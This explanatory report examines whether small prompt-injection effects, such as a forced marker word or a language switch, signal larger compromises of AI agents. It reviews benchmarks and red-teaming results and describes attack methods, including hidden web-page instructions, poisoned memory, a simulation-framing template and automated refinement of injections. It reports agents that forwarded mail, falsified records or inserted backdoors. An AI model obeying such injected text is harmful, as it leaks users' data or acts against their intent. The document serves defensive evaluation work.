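# Small unauthorized behavior changes as warning signs of larger AI agent compromises

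## Prompt injection and the agents it targets

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no authority over it. When the problem surfaced in September 2022, the targets were chatbots, and a successful attacker changed what a chatbot replied. Today's targets include agents, programs that let a language model browse the web, read mail, edit files and spend money, so an attacker who takes control of one can steal data or redirect a payment. In some demonstrations, the agent only adds an odd word to its answer or slips into an accent, and the audience has to imagine a more harmful action. Often nobody has checked whether that action would have worked.

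### Tools in a loop

For years, "agent" had no settled meaning. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, settled on this definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function, such as a web search, that ordinary software runs at the model's request. The model itself only produces text. When that text includes a tool request, the program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result. The model then makes another request or gives its final answer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, adds the other parts of a working system: external data, memory, planning workflows and the privileges that let it act.

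Suppose a travel agent of this kind has tools to search the web, open a page, search its user's mailbox and send an email. The user, writing in English, asks it to recommend a hotel for dates that match a flight confirmation in the mailbox. The model requests a mailbox search to get the dates, then a web search, then the page of a promising hotel. The harness fetches each result and adds it to the model's input. Once the hotel page is added, the input contains text written by a stranger as well as the user's request.

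### One stream of text

By the time the travel agent answers, its model has received the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the emails, the hotel page and any notes the model wrote along the way. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes all of this as "a single continuous stream of tokens", where tokens are the word fragments a model processes. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which mark one stretch as the user's words and another as a tool's output. The model is supposed to respond to the user's text and use the tool's output without obeying instructions in it, but only its training enforces this.

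SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and developers have largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this by passing the visitor's input separately from the command, so that the database never runs the input, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for language models. He points out that a model has no internal separation between data and instructions and simply predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can train it to favor some parts of the text over others, but he thinks a complete fix may never come.

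Ye and colleagues measured how reliably models treat text according to its tag. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could pick up only the effect of the tag. Then they put text that sounded like a user under a tool's tag. The style of a text can evidently outweigh its tag, because in one model the classifier still gave the text an 88% probability of being the user's words and only 9% of being tool output. They also sorted 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data by how far the model had confused the roles. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that leaked data, rose from 2% in the least confused group to 70% in the most confused one.

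A cruder test looks only at a model's outputs. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a model design that keeps instructions and data separate, scores models on 9,160 pairs of an instruction and input data. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to one part or the other and compares the outputs. A model does well if it follows the added instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data. The test directly measures how often a model treats data as instructions, but it doesn't cover what the model would do if the added instruction were harmful.

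A person using an AI agent may not see the instructions that a web page gives it. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a test with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Four reached the model as ordinary page text, because the software that extracted the text ignored the styling that hid them from human readers. A visitor saw a subscription price of £52, but the model received both that price and, a few lines later, a request to say that the subscription was free.

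### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as the main user supplying instructions that are combined with more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker never interacts with the system directly, and the user becomes the victim. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that indirect injection scales with no further effort, since one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

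Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection to the literature in *Not what you've signed up for*. They attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and a mock assistant they had built with search, email and memory tools. In one Bing session, text planted on a page led the chatbot to draw a user (one of the researchers) into conversation and try to get his real name. In the mock assistant, an incoming email made the model forward the same email to everyone in the address book. In another demonstration, injected text got the assistant to store part of the attack in its notes. When the researchers reset the assistant and had it read the notes, it fell under the attacker's control again and talked like a pirate. They remark that in place of the accent "it could be another bigger payload". Given what their other demonstrations achieved, they may well have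 been right, but they tested only the accent in this one. All of these were single illustrations on 2023 models, with no success rates.

Assistants still act on text that their users cannot see. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that only software could read, and both assistants solved the sixth. The request was for complete worked answers, so solving an extra problem was close to the assigned task. An instruction unrelated to algebra would have been a harder test.

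Attackers have adopted prompt injection more slowly than researchers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported no significant adoption by attackers as of November 2025. By July 2026, the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026).

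Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people confuse the terms often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate them. A jailbreak gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. NIST classifies it as a direct attack. McHugh (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that OWASP, which publishes rankings of software risks, counts it as a form of prompt injection. Brodt and colleagues draw a more useful distinction. In their seven-stage "kill chain", injection gets the attacker's text in front of the model, and jailbreaking gets the model past a refusal.

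An attack can combine the two, but injection alone may be enough if the injected text asks for something the model would normally do. McHugh argues that an agent with permission to access a mailbox can likewise misuse it without breaking any safety rule it recognizes. His example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an attacker extract data Copilot was already allowed to read.

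### What limits the damage

How much harm an agent can do when it obeys the wrong person depends largely on its tools. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from conventional security to describe what an attacker needs: a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the travel agent, the source is the hotel page, and the sinks are among its tools. David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An agent without tools can still mislead its user about hotels, but it cannot send the user's mail anywhere. Some tools are more dangerous than they look. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that even fetching a web page can send information out, because the request itself reaches whoever runs the site.

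A tool's permissions limit what an attacker can do with it. An attacker can do much less with a mail tool that can write only to the user's own address than with one that can write to anybody. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of a procurement agent with broad access to an organization's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action in them. For holiday research, OpenAI recommends a browsing mode in which the agent is not logged in to any of the user's accounts.

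The model's own training can also stop an attack. According to OpenAI, attackers who target ChatGPT mostly try to make it pass secrets from a conversation to a third party, and in most known cases they fail because the model refuses. OpenAI is describing its own product, and its account leaves out any attacks that went undetected. The same article describes a 2025 email attack that worked in half of the tests.

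Outside testers have found that attacks on agents succeed more often when attackers put in more effort. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on simulated office tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while an attack that red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) developed against that model succeeded 81% of the time, on user tasks they had held back while developing it. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five injected tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each task.

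Models are still vulnerable to prompt injection after two years of development. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 participants against 13 frontier models. Every model was compromised at least once, and some were compromised far more often than others.

The last safeguard is human approval. ChatGPT's agent asks the user to confirm before it completes a purchase. When it is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, a separate check either shows the user the information and asks for approval or blocks the transfer. The six agencies also recommend mandatory human approval at decision points. Approval works only if the user reads what the agent is asking to do, and OpenAI advises users to check this.

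### The hotel page in three versions

Now suppose somebody has hidden an instruction in the hotel page. In version A, the instruction is for the agent to end its reply with the word "marigold". In version B, it is to reply in Portuguese. In version C, it is to forward the user's booking emails to an outside address.

Versions A and B produce small deviations, which are visible changes in behavior that the user did not ask for and that do little harm on their own. If whoever wrote the hidden text only wants to see whether the agent obeys, the text is a test injection. In that case "marigold" is its marker string, a rare or random word that makes obedience easy to spot. Both versions have an answer-only goal because they succeed if they change what the agent says. Version C has a state-changing goal because it succeeds only if the agent sends messages that it would not otherwise have sent.

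All three versions depend on the model following instructions from a web page. Versions A and B need nothing else. They call no tools, use no permissions, trigger no request for confirmation, and give the model no reason to refuse based on its safety training. Version C also needs a mailbox that the agent can search, a mail tool that can send to strangers, and perhaps a careless click from the user. The model must also not refuse, which is hard to predict because forwarding booking emails is a routine task if the user asked for it, even though it is theft if the instruction came from a hotel page. The user can see "Marigold" and the Portuguese on the screen, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the paper from the red-teaming competition, points out that an attack like version C can leave no trace in the agent's final response.

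If version A or B succeeds, then, what does that reveal about version C? People who treat the small deviation as a warning may be relying on any of four claims, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the rest:

1. A small deviation shows that an injected instruction has reached the agent and changed its behavior.
2. An agent that obeys a harmless injected instruction is more likely than other agents to obey a harmful one.
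3. Complying with a small instruction early on makes the same agent more likely to comply with a larger one later.
4. Attackers try a harmless test injection on an agent before they send the harmful instruction.

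## What a forced phrase or a language switch shows

The first of the four claims is about cause. If the travel agent ends its reply with "marigold", or answers an English question in Portuguese, text on the hotel page may have made it do so. Confidence in that explanation depends on how often the agent would do the same thing without interference. Agents almost never produce a particular random string of letters on their own, but they change language fairly often.

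### Why testers use fixed phrases

A tester who plants an instruction can tell whether the model obeyed it by checking whether the answer contains a particular string. This is less open to argument than judging whether the answer was "influenced", and a computer can check thousands of answers. The method is about as old as the term "prompt injection". In September 2022, Willison was already discussing a translation prompt that hostile input could override to make the model print "Haha pwned".

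Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how well the trick worked in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and put a direct injection where the user's input would go. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-3 printed a string the attacker had chosen.

Perez and Ribeiro report that attacks succeeded less often with harsher strings: 70.0% of attempts with a harmless string, 58.6% with "I hate humans" and 49.3% with "Kill all humans". A tester who picks a harmless phrase will tend to get a higher attack success rate than one who picks a threat. However, the strings differed in more than harshness, and other details of the attack mattered about as much. Changing the length of a separator in the attack text moved the rate by up to 15 percentage points.

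The pattern may not hold for every model. The testing tool garak still includes the phrases from PromptInject, Perez and Ribeiro's framework. In the example run in garak's *Prompt injection*, the violent phrase was the most successful of three probes against GPT-2, appearing in about one in five outputs. GPT-2 had no safety training, which might explain why the violent wording didn't make the phrase less successful.

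Researchers kept using the phrases partly so that they could compare results, which is why *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) reused the same 35 test cases. It also added a sensible first check of whether the model would print the phrase without any manipulation of the prompt.

Madhusudhanan (2026), in *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish*, used a fuller set of controls on one model, Sarvam-105B. Each task had a clean version, a version in which the trusted instructions requested the target string, and a version with the request hidden in untrusted content. The model gave the correct answer in all 23 clean runs, so the target never appeared by accident. It produced the target in 23 of 24 runs when the trusted instructions requested it, so it was capable of doing so. With the injection, and with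 its reasoning mode off, it produced the target in 7 of 24 runs. Eight scenarios are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the injection almost certainly caused those seven outputs.

### Deviations without an attacker

A language switch is much harder to interpret, because it can happen without an attacker. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) introduced a benchmark for this problem, which it calls language confusion. Given an Arabic prompt, for example, a model may reply entirely in English, write some lines in another language, or insert single foreign words.

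Language switches arise partly from how models generate text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks from the most likely ones. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the steps at which a token from the wrong language was among the candidates, using the model Qwen3-8B and text chosen to provoke language switches. The wrong-language token was the most likely choice at 56.74% of these steps. A token in the right language was nearly always in the top three, so the model had a correct option but rated it too low.

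Current agents still sometimes switch languages by mistake. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on 699 agent tasks in 23 languages, with no attacks. A judge model marked a run as inconsistent if even one user-visible passage was in the wrong language. On VitaBench, which covers services such as food delivery and travel booking, between 0.1% and 5.3% of runs were inconsistent, depending on the model. On DeepPlanning, where the agent produces a travel or shopping plan, the range was 10.0% to 42.5%. All five models were less consistent in languages with few training resources, such as Khmer and Telugu, than in widely used ones.

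The direction of the switch matters too. Kuang and colleagues annotated switches in a sample of 2,000 inconsistent runs from two of the benchmarks, and 91.2% of those switches went to English. Many were trivial, such as an agent writing a short English sentence before calling a tool and then carrying on. If a Thai user's agent does this, there is little reason to suspect an attack. There is more reason to suspect one if an English speaker's agent suddenly answers in Portuguese, because models seldom drift that way.

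Difficult tasks can make a model more likely to switch languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that some reasoning models keep to the user's language at every level of difficulty, while others stop doing so, gradually or suddenly, as problems get harder. One Qwen model never reasoned in Arabic when given Arabic problems, even easy ones. Users may not see this reasoning, but anyone monitoring it for odd behavior would constantly encounter language switches.

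Changes in word choice or tone can also have innocent causes. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* attributes this to a reward signal that accidentally favored creature metaphors in training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Someone investigating a goblin mention would have done better to check the personality setting than to look for an attacker.

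A format change is probably the least informative sign. Users often ask for lists, tables and short answers, and agents also get formats wrong on their own. Kuang and colleagues read 20 of the inconsistent DeepPlanning responses and found that 13 had an English preface before the block meant to hold the plan.

| Deviation | Innocent causes | Value as evidence of an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Random marker string | Almost none, apart from quoting the input | Close to proof if the agent wasn't quoting |
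| Ordinary word or phrase | The topic, a habit from training, a personality setting | Weak, unless the page contains an instruction to use it |
| Language switch | Drift toward English, foreign-language sources, hard tasks | Weak if the switch is to English, stronger if it is to a language that neither the user nor the sources use |
| Change of tone | A personality setting, a habit from training, the user's own tone | Weak |
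| Change of format | The user's task, the agent's mistakes, ordinary instructions on a page | Usually very weak |

### From a deviation to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how to combine these innocent rates with the frequency of attacks. In its odds form, it is:

odds of an injection after seeing the deviation = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the deviation if an injection calls for it, divided by the probability of the deviation if no injection does. A ratio of 1 means the deviation is not evidence either way. The odds before seeing the deviation come from the base rate, which is the share of examined cases that are attacks.

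Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 in 2,000 ordinary sessions switches language and 1 in 100,000 sessions switches because of an injection. A million sessions would then include about 500 innocent switches and 10 caused by injections, so about 2% of switches (10 out of 510) would come from an injection.

The odds form gives the same answer. Suppose 1 session in 4,000 contains an injection calling for a switch and the agent obeys 4% of the time, which produces the 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is 4% divided by 0.05% (the 1 in 2,000), which is 80. Multiplying odds of about 1 to 4,000 by 80 gives 1 to 50. The switch makes an injection about 80 times more likely, but the probability is still only about 2%.

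The 4% in the example matches the highest rate reported in *BrowseSafe++*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections from real websites and tried them unchanged on seven models, and the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. Rates this low also make a normal-looking answer weak evidence that a session had no injection. In the example, 96% of the sessions with an injection would show no switch caused by it.

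Suppose the injection asks for a particular string of eight random letters instead of a language switch. There are about 200 billion such strings, so assume that an agent that has not seen the string produces it in at most 1 session in a billion. With the other numbers unchanged, the likelihood ratio is at least 40 million, and the odds become at least 10,000 to 1 in favor of an injection.

Only someone who knew the string beforehand, such as the tester who planted it, can be this near-certain. A user who notices a strange word afterward has to allow for all the other words that would have seemed just as strange. The user can then search the pages the agent read. Finding an instruction to print that exact word would settle most doubts about the cause, but not about the purpose, since the instruction could be a prank or a test planted by the agent's own defenders. "Marigold" would be a poor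 marker on a hotel page, because the agent might just be describing the hotel's garden.

With real rates of innocent switching, the result can be much worse than in the example. Qwen-3.7-Max had a passage in the wrong language in 42.5% of its DeepPlanning runs, so even if an injection made it switch every time, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 2.4. For Gemini-3.1-Pro on VitaBench, where the innocent rate was 0.1%, the maximum ratio is 1,000. An alarm for language switches might be useful for one agent and worthless for another, so a monitoring team would need to measure how often its own agent switches innocently, in its users' languages and on their tasks, before relying on one.

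Base rates are harder to find, but Chen and colleagues offer a partial one. They took about 1.09 million distinct web pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that a classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged as suspicious. Three AI models then judged each page twice, and at least four of the six votes had to be for an injection for the page to count as containing one. Only 5.3% of the pages met that threshold. The share among all the pages the agent read is presumably far lower.

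Even if 5.3% of suspicious pages contained injections, a good detector would raise more false alarms than real ones. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall detection score among the general-purpose models in the study, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Of 1,000 suspicious pages, 53 would contain injections and 947 would not. If the model wrongly flagged the same share of those 947, it would raise at least 130 false alarms and at most 53 real ones.

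### Influence without an injection

Some of those false alarms are understandable, because web pages are full of legitimate instructions, from button labels to help text. Suppose the user asks the travel agent to write a message to the hotel, and the contact page specifies plain text of no more than 500 characters. The agent drops its usual headings and bullet points, so outside text has changed its behavior without any attack.

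A controlled comparison would not distinguish the hotel's character limit from an injection. Chen and colleagues built 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. Running an agent several times on each page in a pair is a good way to find out whether a passage caused a deviation. But the test would give the same positive result for the character limit, because it doesn't determine whether the agent should have followed the text.

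The definition in Damianakis and Psounis's *SoK* (2026) also requires the model's response to violate either the system prompt's rules or the user's original intent. An agent that keeps to the hotel's character limit is still doing what its user wanted, but obeying a note on the same page to recommend the hotel above all others would violate the user's intent.

The definition gives an odd result when the user happens to want what the author wants. Suppose hidden text on a hotel page calls for a reply in Portuguese, and the user is a Brazilian who wrote in English out of habit and is pleased to get Portuguese. Damianakis and Psounis would not count this as an injection, since it overrides nothing the user wanted. The agent has still followed an instruction from the page, and it might follow the next one too. Howard's algebra quiz, with its hidden sixth problem, is a similar case. If the user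 had explicitly asked for Portuguese, the reply would be no evidence that the agent had obeyed the hidden text. The agent would have used Portuguese either way, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1.

On a multilingual page, outside text can change the agent's language without containing any instruction. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) gave two models questions and passages to answer them from, and varied only the language of the passages. The prompts specified which language to answer in. In one setup with Chinese questions, 92.0% of answers were in Chinese when the passages were too, but only 68.4% were when the passages were in English. Many of the answers in the wrong language were still correct. When the models switched languages, they usually switched to English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian, so the language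 of an answer doesn't reliably identify the text that caused the switch. These were 2024-era models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a frontier agent may well drift less.

Checking whether the page is in the same language as the answer can't confirm or rule out an injection. In 24.4% of the pairs in BrowseSafe++, the injection shares no language with the page, and most of these are English injections on pages in other languages.

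The last difficulty is that even a random marker can appear in the output of an agent that resisted the attack. Suppose the travel agent warns its user, as it should, that the hotel page contains a hidden instruction to print a certain string, and quotes the string. garak counts outputs that contain the string, so a scorer built that way would record a successful attack. Madhusudhanan avoids this by requiring the whole output to match the target exactly, and puts outputs that match neither the target nor the correct answer in a third category. But that rule would miss a successful attack from version A of the hotel page, where the marker only ends a longer reply.

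A scorer therefore has to establish whether the agent used the string or only mentioned it, and a warning in the same reply doesn't quite settle that. The model's reasoning was visible in three of Madhusudhanan's successful attacks, and in two of those it recognized the content as untrusted before obeying it. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale, though in separate runs. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the injection as an attack when its only job was to look for attacks.

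## Whether obeying a harmless instruction predicts obeying a harmful one

Suppose the travel agent did end its reply with "marigold" because the hotel page told it to. It is tempting to conclude that whoever wrote the page could also have had the user's booking emails forwarded. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The agent obeyed text that it should only have read.
2. Its obedience does not depend on what the text asks for.
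3. It has the tools to do harm.
4. Nothing later stops the harmful action.

The word "marigold" is direct evidence only that the agent obeyed. The chance of harm is a product of three other quantities:

chance of harm = chance that the agent obeys the harmful instruction × chance that its tools can carry it out × chance that nothing stops the action

Each chance in the product assumes that the steps before it succeeded.

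Most of the evidence concerns whether an agent's obedience depends on what it is asked to do. The premise that obeying a harmless instruction predicts obeying a harmful one has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, an agent obeys harmful instructions as often as harmless ones, so a harmless deviation like "marigold" is as alarming as a theft. In the weak version, agents that obey harmless instructions more often also obey harmful ones more often, though perhaps at a much lower rate. The weak version is enough to make a small deviation a warning sign.

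### Obedience is a rate

A single deviation shows only that the agent obeyed once, even if an injection certainly caused it. In *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow*, Guy (2026) attacked a purpose-built agent and found that the same injected text could succeed once and then fail repeatedly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a similar result from the public red-teaming competition. When the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks, many did not work reliably, even on the models those attacks had originally beaten.

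If an agent ignores a harmless instruction in a test, that is only weak evidence that it is safe. If the agent obeys the instruction one time in five, a tester who tries it once will see the agent ignore it 80% of the time. A tester who tries it ten times will see the agent ignore it every time in about 11% of cases.

### Seven models, two kinds of goal

Chen and colleagues, whose unmodified real-world injections rarely worked, also measured what happens when an attacker keeps revising them. They took 1,024 tasks from their benchmark, BrowseSafe++, each with a web page, a user's request, an injection and an attacker's goal. Seven models attempted the tasks as agents in a sandbox containing files, messages and invented private data. Each attack was judged by a check fixed in advance, based on the agent's answer, the state of the sandbox, or both. When an attack failed, one AI model diagnosed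 the failure and another changed the injection's wording, formatting or position, leaving the user's request and the rest of the page alone. They reset the sandbox before every attempt and stopped after a success or 64 attempts.

The attack success rate here is the share of tasks on which any attempt succeeded. The last column is the state-changing rate divided by the answer-only rate.

| Model | Answer-only goals | State-changing goals | Ratio |
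|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.57% | 7.90% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.43% | 28.52% | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.00% | 59.45% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.86% | 83.51% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.00% | 82.13% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.86% | 90.03% | 0.93 |
| Kimi K2 | 97.00% | 91.41% | 0.94 |

Models that failed more often on answer-only goals tended to fail more often on state-changing goals too. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, is about 0.78. This is only suggestive, because with seven models chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in twenty. The three most resistant models rank in the same order on both measures, and the rankings differ only among the four models that failed on more than 96% of answer-only tasks.

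The two rates differ much more in level than in how they rank the models. Kimi K2's rates differ by less than 6 percentage points, Sonnet 5's by 33 and GPT-5.5's by 53. After an attack changes Kimi K2's answer, it would usually be right to predict that another could make it alter a file or send a message, but the same prediction would usually be wrong for Sonnet 5. The strong version of the premise is therefore roughly true of the most vulnerable models and badly wrong for the most resistant ones.

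However, Chen and colleagues tested milder and harsher goals on different tasks, each with its own page and user request, so some of the gap may come from differences between the pages. Their percentages imply 700 tasks with answer-only goals, 291 with state-changing goals and 33 with other goals. Answer-only goals also cover much more than forced phrases. They include getting an agent to tell its user something false, which may be far from harmless, so the first column doesn't measure how often these models would have printed "marigold".

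Whether an attack succeeded also depended heavily on the task. Sonnet 5 failed on about 314 of the 1,024 tasks, and every other model also failed on 284 of those, although the attacker had revised its injections separately for each model. If the other six models had failed independently, at their own rates for each type of goal, all seven would have failed on fewer than 190 tasks. Some requests evidently succeed against almost any agent, so a single success is evidence about the request as well as the agent.

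The table can also be used to estimate roughly how much one success should change an attacker's expectations. Suppose an attacker doesn't know which of the seven models an agent uses and considers them equally likely. The chance that a state-changing attack will succeed is then 63%, the average of the third column. A successful answer-only attack makes the more vulnerable models likelier, and weighting each model's state-changing rate by its answer-only rate raises the estimate to 70%. After a failed answer-only attack, the same method gives 27%. The failure changes the estimate more because most of these models almost never resist an answer-only attack for 64 attempts. The calculation assumes that, within one model, success on one task is independent of success on another, so an attacker who already knows the model would learn nothing from the success.

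### Changing the goal and keeping the task

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Its benchmark starts from a legitimate task and an acceptable answer. An AI model then writes some instructions that would keep most of that answer but make it incorrect, and others that would make it harmful. In one banking task, the user wants a recurring payment of 50. An injection with an incorrect target moves the payment to the wrong date, and one with a harmful target raises it to 51. For comparison, the paper also uses fixed targets unrelated to the task, such as printing a network error message or praising a brand of hardware.

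They tried three instructions of each kind on every task and did not adapt them to the model. A deviation didn't count if the model also produced it without an injection. The rates below cover about 1,400 language tasks, such as answering questions about a document. Each rate is the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Unrelated fixed target | Incorrect target | Harmful target |
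|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

All seven models obeyed harmful instructions less often than merely incorrect ones, both on language tasks and as agents with tools. On language tasks, the reduction ranged from about a third for DeepSeek to almost four fifths for Claude Opus 5. Perez and Ribeiro saw a smaller effect of this kind in 2022, when GPT-3 printed violent strings less often than a harmless one. Even so, the rank correlation between the incorrect and harmful columns is 0.93, which supports the weak version of the premise well.

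The fixed-target results are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on forced phrases. Every model resisted fixed targets, which were unrelated to the task, better than harmful ones that fitted it. In code completion, GPT-5.6 Sol never followed a fixed-target instruction, but harmful instructions succeeded on 49.5% of tasks. The rank correlation between the fixed-target and harmful results is only about 0.61. Claude Opus 5 is the main exception, as the third most vulnerable model to fixed targets but the least vulnerable to harmful ones. Gong and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to reject instructions that would plainly take it off the user's task while accepting changes that look like part of it.

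Some of the fixed targets direct the user to a suspicious login page, so the comparison isn't purely between harmless and harmful targets. The labels are also imperfect. Three experts checked a sample of the harmful targets for language tasks and agreed that 86.7% were harmful. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a difference as big as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), a study of industrial paperwork, found the same weakness using an actual marker. Five models turned source documents into safety summaries, customs records and similar forms. Some injections told the model to override its instructions and insert a marker text, while others told it to replace true information with false. A Claude Sonnet model obeyed none of the override instructions but 45% of the instructions to falsify information. For GPT-4o, the rates were 30% and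 100%. Half of the injections were in the source document and half were at the end of the prompt, so these rates mix indirect with direct injection.

A tester who used only the marker text would have passed the Sonnet model, which would then have put false data into nearly half of the forms under attack. Watson and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model responded differently because an instruction to correct a piece of information, unlike one to override everything, resembles something a real user might ask for.

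An agent should be more likely to print "Marigold" because the word is harmless, but less likely to print it because it has nothing to do with hotels. The balance between these effects differs from model to model, so a test with a forced phrase can overstate or understate an agent's obedience to harmful instructions. A tester can find out which only by trying harmful instructions on the same agent.

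### One agent, from an echoed word to a full attack

Guy, writing for the security company SpecterOps, tested a single agent with increasingly serious instructions. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could search a knowledge base, run system commands and fetch web pages. Guy planted the instructions in one page of the knowledge base and asked the agent the same question every time. Each run started afresh, so the instructions did not escalate within a conversation.

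Most attempts to make the agent echo a chosen word worked without special phrasing. Getting it to repeat the user's question in a set format worked about half the time at first. Getting it to encode text succeeded only partly because the agent cut the output short. The first version that made the agent run a system command worked about 20% of the time, and a revised version did much better. Web requests were the hardest. Early attempts failed consistently, so Guy had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write variants in batches of 60 to 80. Codex went through hundreds of combinations before finding some that worked. The last stage combined encoding, a command and a web request in one successful attack.

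The echoed word came before a complete compromise, but hundreds of attempts failed in between. The early success would have been a poor predictor of later success for an attacker with one chance, but it was a better one for an attacker with an automated search and an agent to practise on. When Guy switched to Sonnet 4.6, the attacks that had worked on Sonnet 4.5 failed and the model warned of an injection. Further revisions produced one attack that worked 90% of the time and another that worked every time.

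This was one tester attacking one agent, with no count of attempts for most stages. Guy also built each stage on what had worked in the previous one, which raised the later rates.

The agent's resistance depended more on how a request looked than on what it would do. It was far harder to get the agent to run the system command, which only printed a user name, than to get it to echo a word. Sonnet 4.6 even flagged a harmless instruction to encode the user's own question and append it to the answer. Training that makes a model wary of things attackers often ask for could produce this pattern, and it would explain why the agent echoes a plain word so readily.

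### One template for many requests

The public competition provides the best evidence that obedience can carry over from one request to another. Participants made roughly 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, usually without any sign of it in the agent's final response. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

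The organizers grouped successful attacks that had nearly identical text. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one participant, who used a template that presented the situation as a simulation. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The requested actions ranged from marking an important email as read to inserting a backdoor into a program. Where the template worked, the specific request seems to have mattered less than the text around it.

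That finding is weaker than it sounds, because *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* built the groups only from successful attacks. It does not report how often the template failed, or whether anyone tried it in the other 20 scenarios. The next largest group covered only eight scenarios.

The organizers also tested whether attacks that worked on one model would work on others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. But none of the attacks that had worked on the much more vulnerable Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts, describes the same asymmetry.

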